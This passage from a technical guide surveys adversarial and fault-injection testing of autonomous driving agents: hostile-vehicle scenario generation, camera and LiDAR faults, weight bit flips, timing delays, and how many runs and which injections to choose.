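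*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates hostile manoeuvres and renders them as realistic camera videos. It starts from a recorded nuScenes scene and randomly chooses one of the surrounding vehicles as the adversary. A diffusion model, which produces paths by gradually removing noise, proposes a batch of paths that resemble human driving. A simple physical model works out how the vehicle would actually move along each of them. A scoring function penalises leaving the road or hitting anything, and rewards passing close to the tested car. The program keeps mostly the high-scoring paths, adds some noise to them, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and repeats this for several rounds.

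The scoring is essential. In a test on 20 scenes, the full method produced usable samples on which the driving model UniAD failed in 6.17% of cases. That share fell to 3.49% without the repeated rounds and to 0.13% without the scoring. Xu and colleagues render video from six cameras only for the final path, which keeps the run time to about 14 minutes per scene on a server with four graphics processors.

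Before rendering a scene, the program checks that the hostile vehicle hits nothing and that the tested car could have stayed safe by following its originally recorded path. It discards any scene that fails either check. This guarantees that a safe path exists, but it also removes scenes in which a good driver would have had to brake or swerve.

Xu and colleagues tested four driving models on 156 such scenes. They counted a collision when the path planned for the next three seconds hit an object. They also re-rendered the ordinary scenes with the same video model as a second baseline.

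| Model | Original videos | Ordinary scenes rendered again | Scenes with a hostile vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

The collision rates were about 10 to 27 times as high as with the original videos. The re-rendered scenes are a fairer baseline, because artificial images alone raised the rates a little. Compared with those scenes, the rates were about 7 to 19 times as high. The test is open-loop, so it shows that the models plan dangerous paths near an aggressive vehicle, but not how often they would correct those paths in time.

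*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a platform that adapts the attack to each agent by running every scene twice. In the first run, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the tested model drives, and the platform records its path. A prediction model then proposes several paths for a hostile vehicle, and the platform picks one that is plausible, smooth and likely to hit the tested car. The hostile vehicle follows that path in the second run. However, the platform bases its choice on how the agent drove before it met any hostility.

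Even in closed loop, an agent can collide without having driven badly. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a system that checks whether a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. This standard comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. After each collision, CARS repeats the encounter with exactly the same movements of the hostile vehicle, but replaces the agent with a model of such a driver. It attributes the collision to the agent only if the model driver does not crash.

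The model driver follows the agent's recorded path and controls only its speed. After a realistic reaction delay, it brakes gently if it could no longer stop in time were the other car to brake hard, and it brakes harder as a collision becomes imminent. By this standard, the agent could have avoided 88.7% of the collisions that CARS produced on nuScenes scenes. For three other generators of hostile traffic, the share was 7.3%, 21.1% and 44.8%. A tester would therefore have learned little about the agent from more than half of the crashes from each of those three generators. Many also involved movements beyond the limits that Xiao and colleagues set for a real car.

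Whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on the model driver. Xiao and colleagues repeated the check with two other model drivers, which avoided 79.7% and 97.1% of the crashes. All three avoided the crash in 73.8% of cases. At roundabouts the main model avoided only 57.5% of crashes, partly because it can only brake, which gives it few ways to avoid a vehicle coming from the side. A tester can treat crashes that all the model drivers avoid as clear failures of the agent, and individually examine those that only some avoid. CARS doesn't yet cover pedestrians, cyclists or several hostile vehicles acting together.

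### What an attack entry must state

Another tester can't tell what to run from an attack's name alone. For example, the 2022 campaign's Spatial Transformation could mean a slight tilt or an image turned upside down. Each entry in a test plan therefore needs five pieces of information. The values below are examples, not recommended limits.

| | Altered camera image | Printed patch | Hostile vehicle |
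|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can change every image; knows the weights | Can use one wall beside the route; knows the weights | Drives one nearby car; sees only how the agent moves |
| Strength | ε of 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale | Width of 1, 2 and 4 m | Up to 7 m/s² of acceleration or braking, and 3 m/s² sideways |
| Timing | Every frame from 25 m before a junction until the exit | Whenever the patch is in view | Starts 5 seconds before the two cars would meet |
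| Objective | Turn the waypoints 10 degrees to the left | Shorten the path until the car brakes | Cause a crash that a careful and competent driver would avoid |
| Activation check | Waypoints for the clean and altered versions of the same frame | Waypoints for the same frame with and without the patch | Distance between the cars, and any change in the agent's waypoints |

The access an attack assumes determines whether its results can support a claim about real adversaries. A description of that access should cover both what the adversary can change and what they know, since an adversary who can put a patch on a public wall may still need the model's secret weights to design it.

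Strength needs several levels and a unit. For text, the unit might be the number of altered characters or added words.

Timing covers when the attack starts, how long it lasts and how much computing time the adversary gets. Piazzesi and colleagues attacked every simulation step from the start of the run, so a strong attack ended the drive before the car reached a traffic light. An attack that begins shortly before a junction tests the agent where small errors matter more. If the simulator waits while the attack computes, the entry should record this and the computing time per frame.

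An attack's objective should be a formula or rule stated in terms of driving, such as the stopping loss. Causing wrong network outputs is not enough, because many of them leave the car safely in its lane.

The activation check, which tests whether an attack changed the agent's output, has to compare the outputs with and without the attack at the same moment in the same run. Once an attacked car has drifted, its camera images differ from those in the clean run, so comparing the two runs no longer isolates the attack's effect. Random noise of the same size is a useful control for image attacks and patches. If the noise moves the waypoints just as far, optimising the attack has added nothing. Runs in which the attack never changed the agent's output belong in a separate column of the results.

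## Faults to include in a campaign

A fault occurs when a part wears out, gets dirty, overheats or runs late, without an adversary causing it. A fault model describes the fault by its target, type, location, start and duration. For example, the target might be the front camera, the type a frozen picture, and the location the whole image. The freeze might start 10 m before a junction and last half a second.

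### From injection to a crash

Suppose the car is travelling at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and the agent processes ten images a second. The harness injects the half-second freeze by delivering one old image five times in a row.

If the car is waiting at a red light and nothing in view is moving, the old image is identical to the current one. The harness has injected the fault, but no value has changed, so the fault is not active. If the car is moving, the network works from an outdated image and the fault is active. On a straight, empty road, the waypoints may still be almost the same because the road looks much the same 2.5 m further on, in which case the fault is masked. If a pedestrian steps out just after the freeze begins, the agent can't react for those 2.5 m. It may brake late but still stop in time, or it may hit the pedestrian.

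Testers should record whether the fault was active in a run separately from whether the agent crashed. Suppose an agent never crashes in its clean runs but crashes in 5 of 100 injected runs. If the fault was active in all 100, it causes a crash about one time in twenty. If it was active in only 10, it causes a crash half the time, and the overall rate is low only because the fault seldom took effect.

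Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types of fault by duration in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. A transient fault is temporary and hard to reproduce, such as electromagnetic interference that changes one bit of sensor data. An intermittent fault comes and goes, such as when a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) has a loose connection that fails at certain temperatures. A permanent fault lasts until somebody repairs or replaces the part.

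### Camera failures

The broadest list of camera faults comes from Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, who examined how each part of a vehicle camera could fail and how that would affect the picture. The lens can crack, fog up, ice over or lose focus. The sensor can develop dead pixels or stripes. The processor that turns raw sensor data into a picture can stop removing noise or colour fringes, or stop delivering pictures at all. This kind of analysis normally ends by ranking failures by risk, but Ceccarelli and Secci had no reference data for credible ratings, so their list doesn't show how often each failure occurs.

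They then injected 17 of these failures into the images of a driving agent in CARLA. The agent has the same image size as Chen and colleagues' agent, also uses five waypoints, and was also trained on blurred and noisy images. It drove 150 runs with clean images and 150 with each failure, for a total of 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving. The routes were straight roads, single turns and longer drives with several turns, all with 50 vehicles and 30 pedestrians.

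The agent collided in 4 of the clean runs, 5 of the runs with a single dead pixel and 6 of the runs with faint stripes. One or two extra collisions in 150 runs could easily be chance. A black image, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens did the most harm. Even with a black image, the agent completed some of the straight routes because it kept driving ahead and nothing was in the way. Most collisions happened in turns, while the agent could usually still avoid a vehicle directly in front. Some runs timed out because the car stopped for another vehicle and never started again.

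Ceccarelli and Secci also tested 130 versions of the failures on six object detectors, networks that only find cars in a picture. They used 480 or 500 recorded street images per detector and measured average precision, which combines how many of the cars a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The detectors scored 86–90% on clean images.

Results depended heavily on the exact pattern of raindrops on the lens. One detector's average precision was 87% with the mildest of five patterns and 21% with the worst, so testing with only one pattern gives little information about performance in rain generally.

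The detector results don't carry over to driving. Across 16 scratch patterns, the detectors lost only about 1–6 percentage points on average, yet a scratched lens was among the worst failures for the driving agent. This could be because the agent's images were much smaller than the detectors' or because it drove with only one scratch pattern. Both sets of results predate current agents and are useful mainly for choosing faults, not for predicting how a new agent will perform.

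### Combined camera and LiDAR faults

Many cars combine several sensors so that one can make up for another. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested how well this works in Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system with separate modules for perception and decisions. Their tool, FADE, has 16 fault models for the camera and 8 for the LiDAR.

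Each model is a formula with adjustable parameters. For rain on the lens, a pixel inside a streak gets the value

new value = t × original value + (1 − t) × noise

where t is the transparency of the water. With an original value of 200, a transparency of 0.6 and a noise value of 20, the pixel drops to 128. Other parameters set the number, length and angle of the streaks.

Tian and colleagues ran each fault in 100 traffic scenarios and repeated the experiment ten times. In each scenario, a search algorithm varied the parameters to look for harmful values. Violations included collisions, blocking other traffic, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. They counted a violation only if Apollo drove the same scenario safely without the fault. They considered a fault harmful in a scenario only if more than five of the parameter settings caused a violation.

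LiDAR faults caused violations in far more scenarios than camera faults did. On average, a rotated LiDAR caused them in 95 of the 100 scenarios and a displaced one in about 91, while a rotated or displaced camera caused them in fewer than one. The mildest LiDAR fault, noise from a faulty circuit, caused violations in 51 scenarios, compared with 34 for the worst camera fault, a broken lens. Blur caused them in 25 and snow on the lens in 23, but dust and mist each did so in fewer than 2. Apollo relies on the LiDAR for distances and can use it to correct a misaligned camera. An agent with only a camera can't do this, so its tester should not assume that a tilted camera is harmless.

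A mild fault, such as a white-balance error, can affect one specific decision. When the fault tinted the picture red, Apollo mistook a green traffic light for red and stopped, blocking the traffic behind it. When the tint was yellow, it mistook a yellow light for green and drove on. The same fault might have no effect on a route without traffic lights.

These numbers are the shares of scenarios in which the search found enough harmful settings within the allowed range, not crash probabilities. A wider range could raise them.

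The tool also injects co-faults, which are faults in several sensors with a common cause. For example, strong light can overexpose the camera and saturate the LiDAR at once, so neither can make up for what the other misses. Tian and colleagues found that this combination markedly increased violations. Two sensors rarely fail independently at the same time, so testers need to include only pairs of faults with a shared cause, such as light, weather or a hard bump.

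Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some violations with a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered part of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the LiDAR, and shone a powerful torch at the sensors. The car failed in 60% of cases with a partly covered lens, 62% with confetti, 80–82% with a turned or moved LiDAR, and 92% with strong light. These rates suggest that most violations found in simulation are real. However, the team tested only faults that had already done much harm in simulation, so the rates don't show whether faults that looked harmless there would also be harmless on the road.

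### Sensor faults in a model that gives reasons

Some newer driving models write a short reason for each planned path, which gives the tester another output to compare. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter vision-language model that predicts the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds. The tests used 1,996 recorded driving sequences, with the images altered in eight ways. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths, and the share of cases in which the written reason changed. For noise, σ is the standard deviation of the random change to each pixel.

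| Images | Average error | Reason changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 m | – |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 39.0% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 31.9% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% |

The average error rose by only 15% under the heaviest noise, but some individual cases changed greatly. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also measured the deviation between the paths planned from the altered and clean images. It averaged 4.1 m when the model's stated reason stayed the same and 21.8 m when the reason changed. In one typical failure, the model stopped mentioning the car ahead and wrote, just as confidently as before, that nothing needed its attention.

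The deviation of 21.8 m appears to combine the distances between the two paths at all 64 waypoints into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. It can't be the distance at a typical point, because both paths lie on average only about 2 m from the recorded one. If every waypoint moved by the same amount, the deviation would be √64 = 8 times that amount, so 21.8 m would correspond to a shift of about 2.7 m, and 4.1 m to about half a metre. The difference is still clear, and 2.7 m is enough to put a car in the next lane. But Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat any deviation above 5 m as unsafe and describe it as enough to cross several lanes, although a 5 m deviation calculated this way may mean a shift of only 0.6 m.

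A change in the model's stated reason could also serve as a warning. Under mild noise, it flagged 79% of the cases with a deviation above 5 m and gave a false alarm in 4% of the others. Under the heaviest noise, it flagged 63%, with 27% false alarms. The comparison needs a clean copy of the same image, which is available in a simulator but not on the road, so it is easy to add to the activation check in a campaign. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the tester has to reset the random seed before each of the two answers, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj did.

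The test was open-loop and covered one model. It also used new noise for every frame, so it poorly represents dirt or a scratch, which stays in the same place for the whole drive.

### Bit flips in the network

Faults can also occur in the computer that runs the network. The simplest is a bit flip, in which a single stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Its effect depends almost entirely on which bit flips.

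Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign s, eight bits hold the exponent e, a whole number from 0 to 255, and 23 bits hold the fraction f. Except at the two ends of the exponent's range, the value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f / 2²³)

A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 and f = 0, which gives 2⁻¹ × 1. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes this weight.

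| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 0.00000000000000000003 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

In the last row, the exponent changes from 126 (01111110 in binary) to 254 (11111110), and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷. With an input of 0.2, the product is about 3.4 × 10³⁷, which makes the other products in the neuron's sum negligible. Later layers may exceed the largest number the format can hold and produce infinity or "not a number", in which case the agent has no usable waypoints.

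Even this flip can be masked. If the input is 0, the product is also 0. If the product is negative, the sum is too, and many networks replace negative sums with 0 before passing them on. But an image network typically applies the same weight at every position in the picture, so one wrong weight can corrupt a whole layer of features.

A campaign that flips random bits in 32-bit weights will seldom hit the most dangerous one, the highest exponent bit. Of the 32 bits, 23 belong to the fraction, where a flip changes the weight by at most half its value. A hundred random flips would hit the highest exponent bit only about three times, so the average result would look mild. Testers should therefore flip that bit deliberately and report the results separately from those of random flips. In bfloat16, a format common in large models, the exponent also has eight bits, but a random flip hits the highest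 one twice as often because each weight has only 16 bits.

### Transient and permanent hardware faults

The same flip can last for a tenth of a second or for the rest of the drive, depending on where it occurs.

If a bit flip changes an intermediate result, the error usually disappears with the next image because the network recalculates everything. The error may persist if the agent uses earlier frames or a PID controller, which adds up past control errors. Otherwise, the flip matters only if the car is in a critical place when it happens.

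When a brief physical disturbance changes a stored weight, the wrong value stays in memory after the disturbance ends, and the network uses it for every image until the software reloads the weights. A tester who classifies this fault as transient because of its cause, and removes it after one frame, will underestimate its effect.

A stuck memory cell is a permanent fault and always returns the same bit. In the example above, a highest exponent bit stuck at 1 turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ every time the weight is read, even after the weights are reloaded. The same bit stuck at 0 has no effect on weights between −2 and 2, where it is already 0. A campaign that injects only stuck-at-0 faults there could finish without changing a single weight.

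Some memory has error correction, which typically repairs single-bit flips before the network reads them. On such hardware, testers should concentrate on flips of several bits at once and on errors in parts of the processor that the correction doesn't cover.

### Software and timing faults

An agent can also compute the right command but deliver it too late. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), an early fault injector for driving agents in CARLA, injects four kinds of fault: altered sensor data, hardware faults such as flipped or stuck bits, timing faults, and noise in the network's weights. For timing faults, it holds back the network's output for a set number of frames and then replays or drops it. It can also lose data or deliver it out of order.

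Jha and colleagues proposed measures that later campaigns still use in some form. Mission success is the percentage of drives that the agent completes within a fixed time. Violations per kilometre counts collisions, lane violations and driving on the kerb, and divides the total by the distance driven:

violations per kilometre = number of violations / kilometres driven

Six violations over 12 km give 0.5 violations per km, while six over 3 km give 2. This measure corrects for the shorter distance that a disturbed agent often covers. However, a car that stops for good after a fault adds neither violations nor kilometres, so the fault can look harmless. Testers should therefore report mission success as well, because it captures these failures. AVFI also measures the time from the injection to the first violation, which is how long a safety monitor would have to step in.

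In their experiments with a camera-driven agent of that period, violations per kilometre rose significantly as the delay grew, up to a maximum of 30 frames (2 seconds at 15 frames a second). A car at 36 km/h travels 20 m in that time while following old commands. The agent is obsolete, but delay is hardly less relevant now because newer models need much more computation. In tests by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per prediction on a single data-centre processor.

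CARLA's synchronous mode hides this problem, so testers have to add the delay themselves. The delay should be at least as long as the computing time they measure on the hardware meant for the car.

### Injecting perception errors directly

A driving agent can miss a pedestrian because of dirt on the lens, a flipped bit or a poorly trained network. In a proposal first published in 2025, Nascimento and colleagues inject the resulting error, which they call a hallucination, without simulating its cause. They change the information that the perception module passes to the part that controls the car, whereas the usual method is to damage the image and observe how the perception module responds. A single test with a missed vehicle can therefore represent many different faults.

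One study defined six types of error and tested them on a simulated car that had to cross a one-way street with five approaching vehicles. It ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them. About 1 in 100 of the runs without errors had a collision. The table shows how each type of error changed the odds of a collision (the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without).

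| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with clean runs |
|---|---|
| An existing vehicle is missing | × 5.20 |
| A whole region is invisible | × 4.92 |
| All vehicles appear rotated around the car | × 2.52 |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | × 2.23 |
| The information arrives late | × 1.81 |
| Vehicles appear too near or too far | × 1.46 (could be chance) |

The averages hide large differences between settings. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, while one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the perceived vehicles 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, but rotating them to the left had no clear effect. All the traffic came from one side, so the ranking could change at another junction.

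Nascimento and colleagues also varied the duration. Permanent errors multiplied the odds by 3.86 and intermittent ones by 2.34. But in the permanent condition, the program decided once at the start of each run whether to inject the error, using one of five probabilities between 1% and 50%. These average about 18%, so roughly four in five of the runs contained no error. A permanent error that is actually injected must therefore multiply the odds by considerably more than 3.86.

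This also casts doubt on their distance result. The smallest distance between the car and the other vehicles averaged 8.62 m in clean runs and 1.73 m less in the permanent condition. If only 18% of the runs contained an error, even a distance of zero in all of them would lower the average by no more than about 1.6 m. Something besides the injected errors must have reduced the distance, perhaps a difference in how the two sets of simulations ran. The collision results look more trustworthy, since the odds of a collision did not rise at probabilities of 1% and 5% but climbed steadily at higher ones. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often the faults were active.

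The method gives up a good deal of realism. The perceived vehicles come from the simulator's own data with some added error. A simple controller looks for a gap in the traffic and operates only the throttle and brake. Real perception errors depend on the scene. A network is more likely to miss a distant or half-hidden car, and may do so for many frames in a row. The method instead generates intermittent errors from a new random draw about every 15 milliseconds. At a 10% error probability, a vehicle would practically never stay missing for half a second.

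Nascimento and colleagues argue that their method also suits networks that drive directly from sensor data, but many such agents, including SimLingo, have no list of vehicles from which a tester could delete one. The nearest equivalent is to hide the vehicle from the camera while leaving it on the road, so that the agent can still hit it. This tests the same consequence, a car that drives as if the road were clear, but the tester has to build this fault into the simulator.

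### A minimum fault list

The list below covers the faults that clearly caused harm in at least one study, and a few that test parts of the agent the other faults don't. It can't be weighted by likelihood because none of the studies measured how often each fault occurs in real cars. The settings are starting points. Testers should start each short fault once on an ordinary stretch of road and once just before a junction, since most collisions in the runs by Ceccarelli and Secci happened in turns.

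| Fault | First settings | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| One dead pixel | Whole drive | Serves as a control, because it should change almost nothing |
| Blur | Three strengths, whole drive | Among the worst faults for a camera-driven agent, and harmful even with a LiDAR |
| Scratches, rain, ice and dirt on the lens | At least five patterns of each, fixed in place | Results vary widely between patterns |
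| Image noise | σ of 10, 30, 50 and 70 | Shows at what strength the driving begins to suffer |
| Darkness and glare | Brightness × 0.4 and × 1.6; glare on all sensors at once | Strong light can disable the camera and LiDAR together |
| Black or frozen image | One frame, half a second, rest of the drive | Shows whether the agent stops safely when it can't see |
| Tilted camera or LiDAR | 1, 3 and 5 degrees, whole drive | The most harmful LiDAR fault in Apollo; a camera-only agent has no second sensor to correct it |
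| Bit flip in a weight | Highest exponent bit, sign bit and random bits, until reload | One bit can destroy the output, while random flips mostly look harmless |
| Corrupted intermediate value | One image, then every image | Separates transient from permanent hardware faults |
| Late or lost commands | Delays of 0.3, 0.6 and 2 seconds; single lost commands | Synchronous simulation hides delays |
| Missing vehicle | Nearest vehicle, for half a second and for the whole encounter | Stands for many causes, and raised the odds of a collision most |

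## How many runs, and which injections to choose

A simulated run takes only minutes, but the total grows with every setting the tester varies. Testing 4 attacks at 3 strengths on 20 routes in 4 kinds of weather, with 10 repeats of each combination, takes 4 × 3 × 20 × 4 × 10 = 9,600 runs. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, needed about 4.5 minutes per run to test openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. At that speed, 9,600 runs take one machine 720 hours, or 30 days. Clean runs on the same routes and in the same weather, also repeated 10 times, add 800 runs and 60 hours. The eleven faults in the minimum list, at three settings each, would add 26,400 runs and 1,980 hours.

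Even then, each combination gets only ten runs. If the agent fails in about half of them, chance alone can move the measured failure rate by around 30 percentage points in either direction. The plan works better for comparing attacks, because each attack at each strength gets 800 runs across all routes and weathers.

Testers cannot try every possible fault inside the network. Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, counted 21,268,928 weights in the agent that Piazzesi and colleagues had used. With 32 bits per weight, there are about 681 million possible single-bit flips. Trying each one once, on one route, would take a single machine about 5,800 years. Testers therefore have to select which faults to inject, either at random or with a method that looks for dangerous cases.

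### Random sampling and the sample-size formula

If testers draw faults at random, the share of failures in the sample estimates the share among all possible faults. The usual formula for the number of injections comes from *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009):

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults, n is the number to inject, and e is the margin of error. The value of t depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%), and p is the probability that a fault causes a failure. Testers don't know p in advance, so they usually set it to 0.5. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues call this the safest choice because it gives the largest sample.

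When N is very large, the formula reduces to t² × p × (1 − p) / e². For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, that is 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0001, or about 9,604 injections, which happens to be close to the size of the plan above. A margin of three points needs about 1,067 injections, or 80 machine-hours, and five points needs 384.

Once the number of possible faults is large, increasing it further hardly changes how many runs are needed. A tester can therefore draw the bit, route, weather and moment of injection at random for every run, and the failure rate applies to that whole range. Schmedding and colleagues instead injected 1,000 random faults on one curved road in cloudy weather. The agent left its lane in 5.9% of these runs, but that rate applies only to that road. Some faults couldn't take effect there, such as those in the agent's left-turn layers, which are harmless until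 the car has to turn left. In another test by Schmedding and colleagues, a fault in these layers misplaced one of the five waypoints, and the car took the corner too wide and hit a wall.

The margin of error also has to suit the failure rate being measured. A margin of one percentage point is precise for a rate of 40% but nearly useless for a rate of 0.5%.

A sample drawn from the whole network can't show which layer or bit is the most vulnerable. Ruospo and colleagues demonstrate this with ResNet-20, a small image classifier with about 17 million possible faults. A sample of 16,625 faults gives the overall rate to within one point at 99% confidence, but only 27 of them fall in the first layer, so the estimate for that layer could easily be off by almost 20 points. Getting the same precision for every bit position in every layer would take about 4.9 million injections. Ruospo and colleagues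 reduced this to 207,837 by assuming a lower p for bits that barely change a weight. That is feasible for an image classifier, but the same number of driving runs, at 4.5 minutes each, would take nearly two years on one machine. In closed-loop campaigns, testers have time for separate estimates for only a few groups of faults.

### Predicting dangerous faults with a Bayesian network

If one fault in a thousand is dangerous, 1,067 random injections will find about one. Guided search is meant to find more by predicting which faults will cause harm and simulating only those. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presents DriveFI, a guided search tool that makes its predictions with a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others.

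DriveFI measures danger by the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance to the nearest object or lane edge in the car's path, and d_stop is the distance the car needs to stop. In one motorway example, another car cuts in and δ drops from 20 m to 2 m. If a fault raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, δ falls below zero and braking can no longer prevent a crash. If δ had still been 20 m, the car would probably have recovered from the same fault.

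The search has five steps:

1. Drive each scenario without faults and record the driving system's variables at every time step.
2. Train the Bayesian network on clean runs and on runs with random faults, so that it can predict each variable from those that feed into it.
3. Take one recorded moment and one fault, such as full throttle. Set the affected variable to its faulty value and predict the car's speed, heading and steering angle at the next step.
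4. Calculate the new stopping distance. Keep the fault if δ was above zero before it and is zero or less afterwards.
5. Repeat this for every moment and every fault, and then simulate only the faults that remain.

Jha and colleagues applied the method to Baidu Apollo in three CARLA scenarios. Each scenario had 98,400 possible faults (41 types at 2,400 moments), and simulating them all would have taken 615 days per scenario. The search picked out 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours. In simulation, 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard, defined as the car coming within 1 m of an obstacle or leaving the lane. None of the 5,000 random injections run over several weeks caused a hazard.

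The four hours cover only the prediction. Simulating the 561 faults took another 54 hours, and training the network also required runs with random faults. The comparison with random injection is also weaker than it looks. The three scenarios had 295,200 possible faults in total, so 5,000 random draws from that list should have included about eight of the 460 hazardous ones. But 2,400 of the random injections flipped bits in the graphics processor running a different driving system, NVIDIA's DriveAV. The random injections may therefore have caused no hazards more because of the kind of fault than because the faults were chosen at random.

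DriveFI also relies on named intermediate variables, such as the distance to an obstacle. An agent like SimLingo has fewer of these, so a tester would have to build the network from the speed, waypoints and commands, and take the distances from the simulator. It is an open question whether this network would predict hazards as well as DriveFI's does.

### Triggers from a hazard analysis

Rubaiyat and colleagues chose the moment of injection with rules instead of a trained model. They used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that starts from possible accidents and works back to the control actions that could cause them. For a rear-end collision, one such action is accelerating when the car is close to the vehicle ahead and gaining on it. They measured closeness by headway time, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. A car travelling at 20 m/s and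 30 m behind another has a headway of 1.5 seconds, less than the 2 to 3 seconds they considered safe. The test program starts the fault when the car is both too close and gaining on the vehicle ahead, and stops it when that is no longer true.

They ran 5,640 experiments with these triggers and another 5,640 in which the fault started at a random time.

| | Triggered by a rule | Started at a random time |
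|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Runs in which the fault became active | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per active fault | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per run | 23.3% | 29.0% |

Rubaiyat and colleagues conclude that triggers work better than random timing, and triggered faults did produce more hazards per active fault. But random timing produced more hazards for the same number of runs, because the dangerous situation that the trigger waits for never arose in about a third of the triggered runs. Random faults also continued until the end of the run, which gave them more time to do harm.

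A tester can avoid much of this waste by first checking the recordings of the clean runs, which show when and on which routes the trigger condition occurs. Skipping the 1,962 runs in which no fault became active would have saved about 147 machine-hours.

### Searching for critical bits and moments

To find dangerous bits, Schmedding and colleagues rank the network's weights by the Taylor criterion:

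I = (g × w)²

Here w is the weight and g is the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as the weight changes. Their product estimates how much the error would change if the weight became zero. The importance score is this product squared, so a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.0001. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 0.5 scores only 0.000025, although its gradient is 25 times as large. Testers can calculate these scores from recorded driving data, without any closed-loop runs.

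Schmedding and colleagues then flipped two bits in one of the selected weights. The agent from the 2022 campaign left its lane in 12% of runs with faults in the 500 most important weights and 14% with faults in the top 50, compared with 5.9% for randomly chosen weights. Every run in which it left its lane ended in an accident. In openpilot, hazards occurred in 2.6% of runs with faults in randomly chosen weights and 22.7% with faults in the top 50. Few of those hazards became accidents, because openpilot hands control back to the driver when it detects a problem.

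The criterion estimates the effect of removing a weight, but flipping the highest exponent bit can make the weight enormous, so a tiny weight can rank low and still be dangerous. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by testing the bits themselves, and they also choose when to flip them.

They start with the 100 most important weights by the Taylor criterion. They flip one candidate bit at a time, run the network on recorded drives, and measure how far the planned path moves in a chosen direction, such as forward to cause unwanted acceleration. They keep the bit that moves the path most and repeat the search to find a second. In the simulator, openpilot drives normally until a rule similar to those of Rubaiyat and colleagues detects a dangerous situation, and then the program loads the fault.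 For example, it loads the acceleration fault when the headway is short and the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead.

Zhao and colleagues ran the full method 400 times, 20 for each combination of five fault types and four traffic scenarios. The table shows the share of runs that ended in an accident.

| How the two bits were chosen | Random moment | Moment chosen by a rule |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0% | 0% |
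| From the top 50 weights by the Taylor criterion | 0% | 0% |
| From the top 20 weights by the Taylor criterion | 3% | 1.5% |
| By testing individual bits | 80.5% | 85.5% |

Almost all the improvement comes from the choice of bits. Choosing the moment raised the accident rate by only 5 points, though it shortened the average time to a hazard from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds. The random moments already fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead, so choosing the moment might help more in ordinary traffic.

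The comparison is unfair to the Taylor criterion. For the first three rows, Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits, while their own search could also choose exponent bits, which can change a weight far more. Part of the difference probably comes from the kind of bit rather than the search. The method also worked on a newer version of openpilot that stores its weights in 16 bits, where rule-based timing led to an accident in 27.5% of runs.

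### When a guided search can give a failure rate

None of these hit rates measures how often a fault leads to a failure. DriveFI's 82% is the share of its predictions that proved correct. The 460 confirmed hazards are about 0.16% of the 295,200 possible faults, but this is a minimum because Jha and colleagues did not simulate all the faults that the search rejected.

A tester can recover a rate by also drawing a random sample from the rejected faults and weighting each group by its size:

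overall rate = W₁ × p₁ + W₂ × p₂ + …

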